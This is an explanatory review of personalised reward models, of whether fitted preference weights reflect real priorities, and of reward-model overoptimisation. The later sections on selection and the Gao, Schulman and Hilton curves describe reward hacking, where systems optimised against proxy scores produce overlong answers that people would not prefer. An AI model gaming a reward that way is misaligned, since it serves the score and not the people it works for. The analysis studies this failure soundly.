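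Refitting only the last layer of a group-average reward model to each new user did no better than leaving the model unchanged, apparently because training on pooled choices had not kept the features on which users disagreed. People may therefore differ even when personal weights on an existing reward model's features don't help, because those may be the wrong features. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in their prompts.

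The simulated users make personalisation look more valuable than it may be for real people. Their weights are all +1 or −1, so users differ only in the signs of their weights. They also never make mistakes. When every property is equally likely to be liked or disliked, the average user has no preferences, so the group average is bound to be useless. As Barreto and colleagues made users more alike, the group-average model caught up.

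A further experiment used existing reward models in place of users, eight on one dataset and ten on another, and each took a turn as the newcomer. These models were trained on human choices, so their disagreements are more realistic. With fifty examples to adapt to, the reward-feature model matched or beat the group average in most cases. The researchers had first removed every comparison on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority, which again excluded the comparisons a group average predicts best.

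### Mixtures of shared preferences

Partial pooling with a bell curve suits a population in which most people are near the average. It works less well if half the readers want long summaries and half want short ones, since it pulls everybody towards a middle where nobody is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, instead describe each person as a mixture of a few shared prototypes. In one version, a prototype $g_k$ turns a prompt $x$ into a description of the ideal reply, and person $h$ scores reply $y$ by how well it matches her own blend of those ideals:

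$$r_h(x, y) = f(y) \cdot \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{hk}\, g_k(x)$$

The function $f$ and the prototypes are the same for everyone. The personal shares $a_{hk}$ can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a newcomer requires only $K - 1$ numbers, or one when there are two prototypes. The researchers acknowledge that, as a result, the model can't represent someone whose preferences lie outside the range of the prototypes. For example, if every prototype favours explanations of causes, no mixture of them describes a reader who dislikes such explanations.

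For a simplified linear version of the model, Chen and colleagues prove that the excess error for people who weren't in the training data grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + D K^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{T}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. $D$ is the number of features, $N$ the number of training raters and $T$ the number of comparisons from each person. The second part depends on the number of prototypes and not on the number of features, which is why a newcomer may need to make only a few picks. The first part is the price of learning what people share. With 4,096 features, it falls below 1 only when there are more than 16 million training raters. Real systems need far fewer, because the proof covers the worst case and assumes items that vary equally in every direction. But the result shows where the burden goes: a newcomer can rate little because many others have rated a lot.

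On pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, a task much like the news reader's, PAL predicted 91.6% of new raters' choices after seeing ten comparisons from each. That is close to the 92.8% it predicted for raters in the training data. A group-average method predicted 55.4% of the new raters' choices. Another personalised method predicted 91.0% for raters in the training data but only 55.3% for new ones, because it treats all new raters alike.

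But these choices were simulated from the length of the summaries. One group of raters always prefers the longer summary and the other the shorter, so a single comparison between summaries of clearly different length would reveal which group someone belongs to. The experiment shows that PAL can place a newcomer when people have opposite preferences about one known feature, but it provides no evidence that real people's preferences differ in this way.

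PAL's test on human choices used Pick-a-Pic, in which people choose between two AI-generated images. The test included no new raters. PAL was trained on the same version of the data as PickScore, a leading group-average model. On the test pairs that didn't overlap with the training data, PAL predicted 70.0% of choices correctly, against 68.0% for PickScore. On the pairs that did overlap, which made up 58% of the test set, PAL scored 79.3%, another example of how much a leak can inflate a model's score. Personalisation may not explain the two-point gain over PickScore, because PAL could also beat the earlier models with a single prototype, which gives everybody the same preferences. Chen and colleagues suspect that the strict instructions given to raters made their choices too uniform for personal weights to matter.

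The researchers created disagreement by adding colour filters to the images and simulating one group that prefers red tones and another that prefers blue. PAL then reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a group-average model.

### Results from 2026

Newer work tests personalisation on more realistic material, with mixed results. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a language model write up to thirty candidate texts in a user's style and a reward model pick the best. They compared one global reward model, fitted to all users, with a separate model for each user. For product reviews, the separate models picked worse candidates than the global model, even though each was trained on its own user's material.

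Averaged across users, the personal models' scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the true scores, slightly above the global model's 0.40. But for a quarter of the users, the correlation was below 0.1 because their personal models gave nearly the same score to everything. The global model had no such failures. In a task with news headlines, the personal models failed for the users whose candidates differed least in quality, which left the models little to learn from.

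Zhang and He largely fixed this by having each personal model also estimate its own uncertainty, so that examples it couldn't predict counted for less in training. The failures disappeared, and selection now improved steadily on all five tasks as the number of candidates grew. So these users' histories contained personal information that the simpler models hadn't used. But the study compares only a single model for everyone with a separate model for each person. A personal model that starts from the global one and departs from it only as far as the data justify might also have avoided the failures.

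The study's true score for a candidate text was its overlap in wording with what the user had actually written, which measures imitation of style more than priorities. No users chose between texts. They were also the twenty or thirty people with the longest histories for each task, and 80% of each person's data went into training. The findings are therefore weak evidence about a newcomer who has made forty choices between texts.

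*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human checkers scored how well the replies met the user's wishes, giving 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 to replies that followed the list and 1.4 to 1.5 to replies that avoided it.

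The best model chose the intended reply 75.9% of the time in its best category, without seeing any information about the user. A score that far above chance means that most of these personal wishes were also things people in general would want, though Ma and colleagues present it as a failure to personalise. The checkers also scored the rejected replies between 0.3 and 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so the replies differed in general quality too. The top scorer, Gemini-3-Flash, had also written the replies.

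Among models fine-tuned for personalisation, PAL scored 49% to 51%, close to guessing. A group-average Bradley-Terry model scored 58% to 61%, and two other personalised methods, VPL and GPO, reached about 67% in two of the three categories. The researchers had to adapt these methods because the data had only one question per user, which left no earlier choices on other questions for learning a person's weights. The wishes are also specific to each question, so satisfying them doesn't require any stable priorities.

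The best recent evidence for personalisation comes from *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In this system, a language model reads a few of a person's past choices, describes that person, writes a weighted list of criteria for the question at hand, and scores the replies against that list. The system doesn't fit numerical weights to features. The researchers tested it on choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 people from PRISM, using a collection that others had filtered for difficult and highly personal cases.

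On the Arena data, the personalised system's accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice from the user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. A group-average Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 67.2%, so the personalised system did worse than the group average when it had only one or two choices. A properly pooled model would start at the group's accuracy and rise from there. Zhang and colleagues argue that three choices are the minimum for seeing a consistent pattern. They may be right, but it is odd for accuracy to jump eight points with the third choice and not rise with the fourth. Each figure has a standard error of around two points, so some of this pattern could be chance.

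With three choices, the system beat the group average by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. PAL, VPL and GPO all scored 57% to 58% on both, well below the group average. A larger version of the system still beat a larger group-average model, by 2.3 and 2.8 points.

Personalisation may not explain all of these leads, because the system also reasons in words before it scores replies and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't. Stronger evidence comes from replacing the person's own history with the histories of eight similar users, which lowered accuracy by 5.8 points to 66.9% on Arena and by 7.7 points to 57.7% on PRISM. The person's past choices therefore contained some information that similar people's choices did not, although the person's earlier conversations may also have been closer in topic to the test question.

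The researchers present a separate test as evidence about unseen users with little history. The system ranked six language models by the quality of their answers, and its ranking correlated with a reference ranking at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.62 for a much larger general model. With six models to rank, the correlation can change only in steps of 0.057. The system was one step ahead in two categories and one step behind in the third. The reference ranking came from other language models, so this test adds little evidence about unseen users.

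### The tests side by side

All the tests below used new comparisons, but none set aside a whole topic within a person's ratings.

| Test | Preferences | New raters | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues, one weight | Human | Yes | Group model | AUC up by at most 1.1% |
| Barreto and colleagues, thirteen likes and dislikes | Simulated | Yes | Group model | Better, at about 70% |
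| Chen and colleagues, summaries | Simulated from length | Yes | Group model, 55.4% | 91.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, images | Human | No | Group model, 68.0% | 70.0%, perhaps not from personalisation |
| Zhang and He, product reviews | Overlap with the user's own writing | No | Global model | Worse at first, better after a change in training |
| Ma and colleagues | Lists of wishes, with replies written to match or avoid them | One question each | Group model, 58% to 61% | 49% to 68%, depending on the method |
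| Zhang and colleagues, three past choices | Human | Unclear | Group model, 67.2% and 63.3% | 72.7% and 65.3% |

The gains are largest with simulated raters who want opposite things. With human choices, the gains range from about one point to five or six, and Prolific found no gain when it added information about individual raters to its models. Real raters may agree more than simulated ones, or the instructions they follow and the replies they see may give them few chances to disagree.

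An analyst can check how much of a gain is personal by fitting the same model to somebody else's ratings. She first fits it to one reader's forty picks and tests it on that reader's held-out picks. She then fits it to forty picks by a randomly chosen rater who judged the same summaries, and tests it on the first reader's held-out picks again. If accuracy hardly changes, the model has learned what readers in general want. The check needs no new data, and it keeps the model, the items and the number of ratings the same. None of the comparisons with a separate group-average model keeps all three the same.

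## Whether accurate prediction shows that the priorities are right

Suppose a model fitted to the reader's forty picks predicts her choices between new summaries better than the group average does. That is enough for a newspaper that wants to rank similar summaries for her. But it doesn't show that the model's weights match her priorities, because a model with quite different weights might have predicted her choices just as well. This matters to a psychologist who wants to explain her choices, and to a developer who wants to train an AI system on the model's scores, since training can produce summaries unlike any in the test.

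### When choices reveal the weights

The proofs by Ge and colleagues help explain why predicting choices is so much easier than recovering weights. They assume that no weight is negative and that the weights add up to 1, so the analyst already knows that the reader likes more of every feature and only has to learn how much each one counts. If the reader never errs, she picks summary $a$ whenever $w \cdot d$ is positive. Each pick therefore shows on which side of a boundary one difference vector lies. Leaving out a constant, the number of comparisons needed to learn such a boundary is

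$$T \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of features, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable share of wrong predictions and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of doing worse than that. With ten features, 10% wrong predictions and a 5% chance of failure, $T$ is about 130. The result holds for any source of pairs, provided the test pairs come from the same source. If that source never supplies pairs that would separate two sets of weights, the difference between them doesn't affect the test either.

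Recovering the weights is harder. Suppose one summary in every pair is better on every feature. A reader who never errs will always pick that summary, whatever her weights are. The analyst can predict all her picks, but even a million of them would not rule out any set of weights. Ge and colleagues use this case to prove that recovery can be impossible.

A reader's mistakes can help show her priorities. If she follows the Bradley-Terry formula, she sometimes picks the worse summary, and how often she does so depends on her weights. If her weights are 1.2 on figures and 0.8 on causes, and one summary is better by 1 unit on figures and 0.2 on causes, she picks it 80% of the time. If the two advantages are swapped, she picks it 74% of the time. The difference shows that figures count for more, but it would take about 880 picks for the difference to be twice its standard error. About 100 picks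 would be enough if, in each pair, one summary were better by one unit on figures and the other by one unit on causes.

For raters who follow a known formula of this kind, Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood satisfies

$$\sqrt{(\hat{w} - w)^\top \Sigma \,(\hat{w} - w)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{n + \ln(1/\delta)}{T}}$$

with probability $1 - \delta$. Here $C$ is a constant and $\Sigma$ is the average of $d\,d^\top$ over the rated pairs. The left side is the typical error in the predicted utility difference for a rated pair. It limits the error in the weights themselves only if the pairs differ substantially in every direction. In the earlier example where figures and length rose together in 38 of forty pairs, a squared error in the balance between the two weights counts only a nineteenth as much as one in their sum.

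The analyst also has to know which formula describes the reader's mistakes. This condition is hard to meet, since De Peuter and colleagues found signs that a wrong account of how people choose can distort the weights while barely affecting predictions.

An analyst who designs the questions can do much better. With two weights, each answer could halve the range of possible angles. Ge and colleagues extend this to any number of features by halving the region of possible weights along one direction until it is narrow enough, then moving to the next. The number of questions grows roughly as $n \log(\sqrt{n}/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is now the acceptable distance from the true weights. For ten features and a distance of 0.05, 54 questions are enough if the reader makes no mistakes.

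The method assumes that the analyst can produce a pair with any chosen difference in features. For news summaries, a writer would have to meet ten exact targets at once. The questions also get harder as the search goes on, because each one is close to a tie under the weights that are still possible. Ge and colleagues deal with mistakes by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. But if the reader prefers one summary 52% of the time, telling this from an even split takes about 2,500 repeats, and nobody would give 2,500 independent answers to one question. Some methods tolerate a limited number of inconsistent answers, but *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) still assumes that people never make mistakes.

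### Finding the model that produced the answers

The same problem arises when an analyst compares models with different features, such as embeddings from several neural networks, and concludes that the one that predicts best represents things most as people do. Avitan and Golan tested whether that conclusion is safe by generating the answers themselves, so that they knew which model was right:

1. They took 20 vision networks of varied design and fitted each to 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgements from THINGS. If $X$ holds a network's features for every photograph, the fitted similarities are $S = XWW^\top X^\top$, where $W$ is a square table of weights that can mix all the features with each other.
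2. They adjusted the randomness of each fitted network until its answers varied as much as people's do, using the agreement ceiling for these photographs.
3. They picked one network as the source and drew synthetic answers from it for a random set of triplets.
4. They fitted all 20 networks, including the source, to these answers from scratch, and tested them on triplets of photographs left out of the fitting.
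5. They counted the simulation as a success if the source predicted the test answers best.

There were 600 simulations at each of 18 sample sizes, with 30 random draws for each of 20 sources. Guessing would find the correct source 5% of the time.

| Synthetic judgements used for fitting | Simulations in which the source predicted best |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Under 20% |
| 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | Under 80% |

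The success rate had levelled off by the largest samples, so more data of the same kind would probably not help much. The errors also followed a pattern. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 often came first on answers that another network had produced, and four of the 20 networks ranked below second place on average when predicting their own answers. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the success rate levelled off near 70%. Even the the source network's general type of training could be identified only 73.7% of the time.

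This measure is strict because it counts a source that comes a close second as a failure. The networks are specific to vision, and the success rate depends on which ones are in the list. But the test is too easy in another respect, because the right model was always among the candidates, whereas no network in a real study works exactly as people do. Avitan and Golan therefore regard success in such simulations as necessary but not sufficient.

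### Why fitted models look alike

Flexible fitting can turn different features into the same predictions. Suppose one model describes each summary by its figures and its causes, and another by the sum of the two and the difference between them. The first gives figures a weight of 1.2 and causes 0.8. The second can match it exactly with weights of 1.0 on the sum and 0.2 on the difference:

$$1.0\,(\text{figures} + \text{causes}) + 0.2\,(\text{figures} - \text{causes}) = 1.2\,\text{figures} + 0.8\,\text{causes}$$

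The two models give the same score to every summary anyone could write, so no held-out test can show which one better describes how the reader thinks. A developer can use either model to score new summaries, so the difference matters only to someone who wants to explain the reader's choices.

Fitting a full table $W$ makes vision networks more alike, though they are not exact rearrangements of one another. A network with at least as many features as there are training photographs could usually reproduce any table of similarities of the form $S$ among those photographs. Such networks would then differ only in their predictions for new photographs. Avitan and Golan compared the distances between photographs before and after fitting, and found that all the networks had moved closer to a model built directly from human judgements. A source was harder to identify when fitting had changed it greatly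 or when its fitted features varied in many directions, because other networks then predicted its answers relatively well.

The number of weights alone doesn't explain the failures. Reducing every network to its top 500 principal components, to give them all tables of the same size, did not improve the success rate. Restricting the fitting, for example by allowing each feature only its own weight, did improve it, but the networks then predicted human judgements less well. On the human data, several networks with full tables came close to the ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. An analyst who chooses the most flexible method because it predicts best may therefore learn the least about why it predicts well.

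### Why selection favours overscored items

A developer usually generates many summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, or trains a system to produce high-scoring ones. Every score contains some error, and a summary whose score is far too high is more likely to be chosen. The chosen summary's score is therefore usually too high, even if the model's errors average zero over all summaries.

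Suppose the true appeal of summaries and the model's errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model then picks the better of two random summaries 75% of the time, which would be a good result in many of the tests described so far. The table shows what happens when a developer uses the model to choose from larger sets.

| Summaries to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's true appeal | True appeal of the best summary |
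|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of every winning score is error. In general, if $X$ is the true appeal, $Z$ is the error, and both average zero, a summary with score $\hat{x}$ has an expected appeal of

$$E[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

The chosen summary is worse than its score indicates, but choosing from more summaries still helps. The outcome can be worse if the model's errors are systematic. Suppose the model has learned to reward length because the longer summaries the reader rated tended to contain figures. The highest-scoring of a thousand candidates may then be a rambling summary far longer than any the reader rated, and the highest-scoring of ten thousand would probably be even longer. Sun's argument that a reward model only has to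 rank responses correctly still applies, but the ranking has to be correct among the unusual responses that selection finds.

### Gao and colleagues' curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far selection can go before it does harm. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then used the smaller models to choose a language model's replies or to train the language model, and scored the resulting replies with the gold model.

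They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence $K$, which is how far the distribution of replies has moved from that of the original system. For choosing the best of $N$ replies, $K = \ln N - (N-1)/N$, or about 3.6 when $N$ is 100. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-$N$ selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{best} = \sqrt{K}\,(\alpha - \beta\sqrt{K}), \qquad R_{RL} = \sqrt{K}\,(\alpha - \beta \ln\sqrt{K})$$

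Both curves rise and then fall, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. For illustration, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the first curve peaks at 1.25 when a developer picks the best of about 1,400 replies and falls to 1.16 when the developer picks the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000.

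"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links $\alpha$ partly to ordinary error, which makes gains smaller than the scores predict. It attributes the eventual fall, and so $\beta$, mainly to replies unlike those in the training data. In related experiments, systems had produced very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also improved the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. That threshold comes from training whole networks, so it doesn't apply directly to fitting ten weights.

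*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also appears in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Collecting new ratings as the system changes delays the fall. If a developer covers the same total distance in $k$ equal steps and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta\sqrt{K}\ln k$, provided $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

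The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people. Unlike the model, people can change their minds, and their ratings can differ from what they really want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out errors of this second kind.

### Sampling error and reward shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the errors that more test data can reduce from those it can't. They consider a developer who measures a trained system's average score on $m$ prompts with $k$ replies each, and bound the gap between that measurement and the true value:

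$$\underbrace{(1 + 2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2mk}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{C\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}} + \underbrace{\beta\, E\lvert \ell - \ell_\tau \rvert}_{\text{clipping}}$$

The bound holds with probability $1 - \delta$. $\beta$ is the size of the penalty for moving away from the original system, not the coefficient in Gao and colleagues' curves. The penalty depends on $\ell$, the logarithm of how much more likely the trained system is than the original to give a particular reply. Developers often cap extreme values of $\ell$ at $\tau$, which gives $\ell_\tau$ and adds the last term to the bound.

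The middle term matters most for whether priorities carry over. $L$ is the reward model's average squared error on the kind of material that people rated. $C$ measures how far the trained system's prompts and replies have moved from that material. It is the square root of the average of $q^2$ over the rated material, where $q$ is how many times more common each prompt and reply is with the trained system than in the rated material.

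For best-of-$N$ selection from the system that produced the rated replies, on the same kinds of prompt, $C$ is $N/\sqrt{2N-1}$. If the reward model is typically off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward-shift term is 0.23 for the best of 10 and 0.71 for the best of 100. For the best of 1,000 it exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative. With no penalty, four replies per prompt and $\delta = 0.05$, increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the sampling term from 0.07 to 0.007 but leaves the reward-shift term unchanged.

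This is a worst case, in which the reward model's errors are concentrated on the replies that selection favours. Real errors may be much smaller. The developer can't calculate $L$ from comparisons, because it depends on true rewards that nobody observes. If the system produces something that never occurred in the rated material, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. It is still reasonable advice to improve the reward model on the rated material and to collect new ratings closer to what the trained system now produces.

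Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true appeal of each reply is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all replies is relevant to any one prompt. After $T$ comparisons, the gain in true appeal is at most

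$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pT)\}}$$

The second limit holds because $T$ comparisons involve at most $2T$ replies. About $2pT$ of these are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many independent draws is unlikely to be far above average. In this model, forty comparisons could help a developer choose among at most eighty summaries, and searching beyond those would not help.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They chose the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score along each curve rose linearly with $\sqrt{\ln T}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons, and this accounted for 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model. $\sqrt{\ln T}$ grows only from 2.5 to 3.6 as $T$ grows 500-fold. A line in $\ln T$ fitted the smallest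 model almost as well, but $\sqrt{\ln T}$ gave a better fit for the two larger reward models.

The reward models improved the choice of replies even though the experiment used new prompts and new replies, so the learned scores did carry over to unrated examples. This contradicts the theory's assumption that ratings give no information about replies nobody rated, which is more extreme than most sceptics would claim. The good fit therefore supports the formula as a description of how slowly the gains grow, but not the assumption behind it. The researchers used the gold model to find the peak of each curve. A developer with only human ratings would need new ratings to know when to stop.

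### Testing the weights directly

The simplest way for the analyst to test the weights is with pairs of summaries that differ in only one aspect. For example, an editor can remove some of the figures from a summary and change nothing else. If the two versions differ by one unit in figures, and figures have a weight of 1.2, the reader should pick the fuller version 77% of the time. Twenty such pairs give a standard error of about 9 points, which is small enough to show that figures matter but too large to distinguish a weight of 1.2 from one of 0.8, which predicts 69%.

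Such edits rarely change only one feature of a summary. Removing figures makes the summary shorter, and adding filler to restore the length changes the style. A reader who likes figures and never errs would choose the version with them every time, which shows that she likes figures but not how much. She may also care about a figure only when the summary explains it, so the effect of removing it depends on what else the summary contains. When two summaries differ in only one respect, readers notice that difference and may give it more weight than they would in ordinary reading.

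The analyst can measure relative weight with pairs that set two aspects against each other. She gives one summary an advantage of one unit in figures and increases the other's advantage in causes until the reader picks each summary half the time. With the reader's true weights, that happens at 1.5 units. Nine such ratios can connect ten aspects, and any further ones serve as a check. If a unit of figures is worth 1.5 units of causes, and a unit of causes is worth 8 units of tone, a unit of figures should be worth 12 units of tone. Blair and colleagues' rewritten debate statements also set two aspects against each other, and they exposed a weakness that natural statements had mostly hidden.

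A trade-off test can't reveal an aspect the analyst didn't think to vary. Some exchange rates may also be impossible to measure, since there may be no summary whose tone is 12 units better than another's. The result can also depend on the form of the question. In the road safety study that Slovic describes, people's answers implied very different exchange rates when they chose between programmes than when they filled in a missing number. An analyst who wants to predict picks should therefore measure exchange rates by having people pick.

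Since people can rate only a few pairs, it makes sense to choose those on which rival models disagree, as Avitan and Golan recommend for comparing networks. The weights 1.2 and 0.8 fitted as well as the weights 0.2 and −0.2 when every summary had the same length limit. But when one summary is better on both figures and causes, the first weights predict that people will choose it 88% of the time, and the second predict 50%. Over twenty such choices, people would pick the better summary about 18 times if the first weights are right and about 10 times if the second are, which is usually enough of a difference to decide between them.

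A third kind of test, which needs no new ratings, is to fit the model separately to two halves of the items that have no summaries in common. If the weights represent stable priorities, they should be similar in both halves. With forty picks, though, each half has at most twenty, so the standard error is at least 0.45 for each weight and at least 0.63 for the difference between two estimates of the same weight. Estimates of 1.2 and 0.6 for the weight on figures would differ by less than one standard error, so they would not be good evidence that the priorities are unstable.

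The two halves can also agree when the weights are wrong. If longer summaries keep more figures in both halves, both fits will confuse length with figures in the same way. A strong ridge penalty also makes the halves agree by pulling both sets of weights towards the same target. Two fits pulled all the way to the group average would match perfectly but show nothing specific to the person. Splitting by topic or by writer is a stricter test than splitting at random, because accidental correlations are less likely to be the same in both halves. The analyst should also compare the two fits' predictions for new pairs, since correlated features can produce different weights with nearly identical predictions.

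The analyst can simulate raters with invented weights and compare her estimates with those weights. She can do this before recruiting anyone, using the actual pairs and a realistic amount of inconsistency. If figures and length nearly always rise together in those pairs, the simulation will show that she can't separate their weights reliably. Asking people whether a fitted profile sounds right is no substitute, since participants in Wojtowicz and colleagues' film experiment preferred profiles that predicted their choices no better than the alternatives.

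A standard simulation gives the simulated raters the same features and choice formula as the fitted model, so it can't show whether either is wrong for real people. The analyst should also simulate raters whom the model can't represent. For example, one might care about length when the model has no feature for length, and another might value figures only when the summary explains them. If the model predicts these raters' held-out choices well but gets their priorities wrong, then equally good predictions for a real rater are weak evidence that the model has her priorities right.
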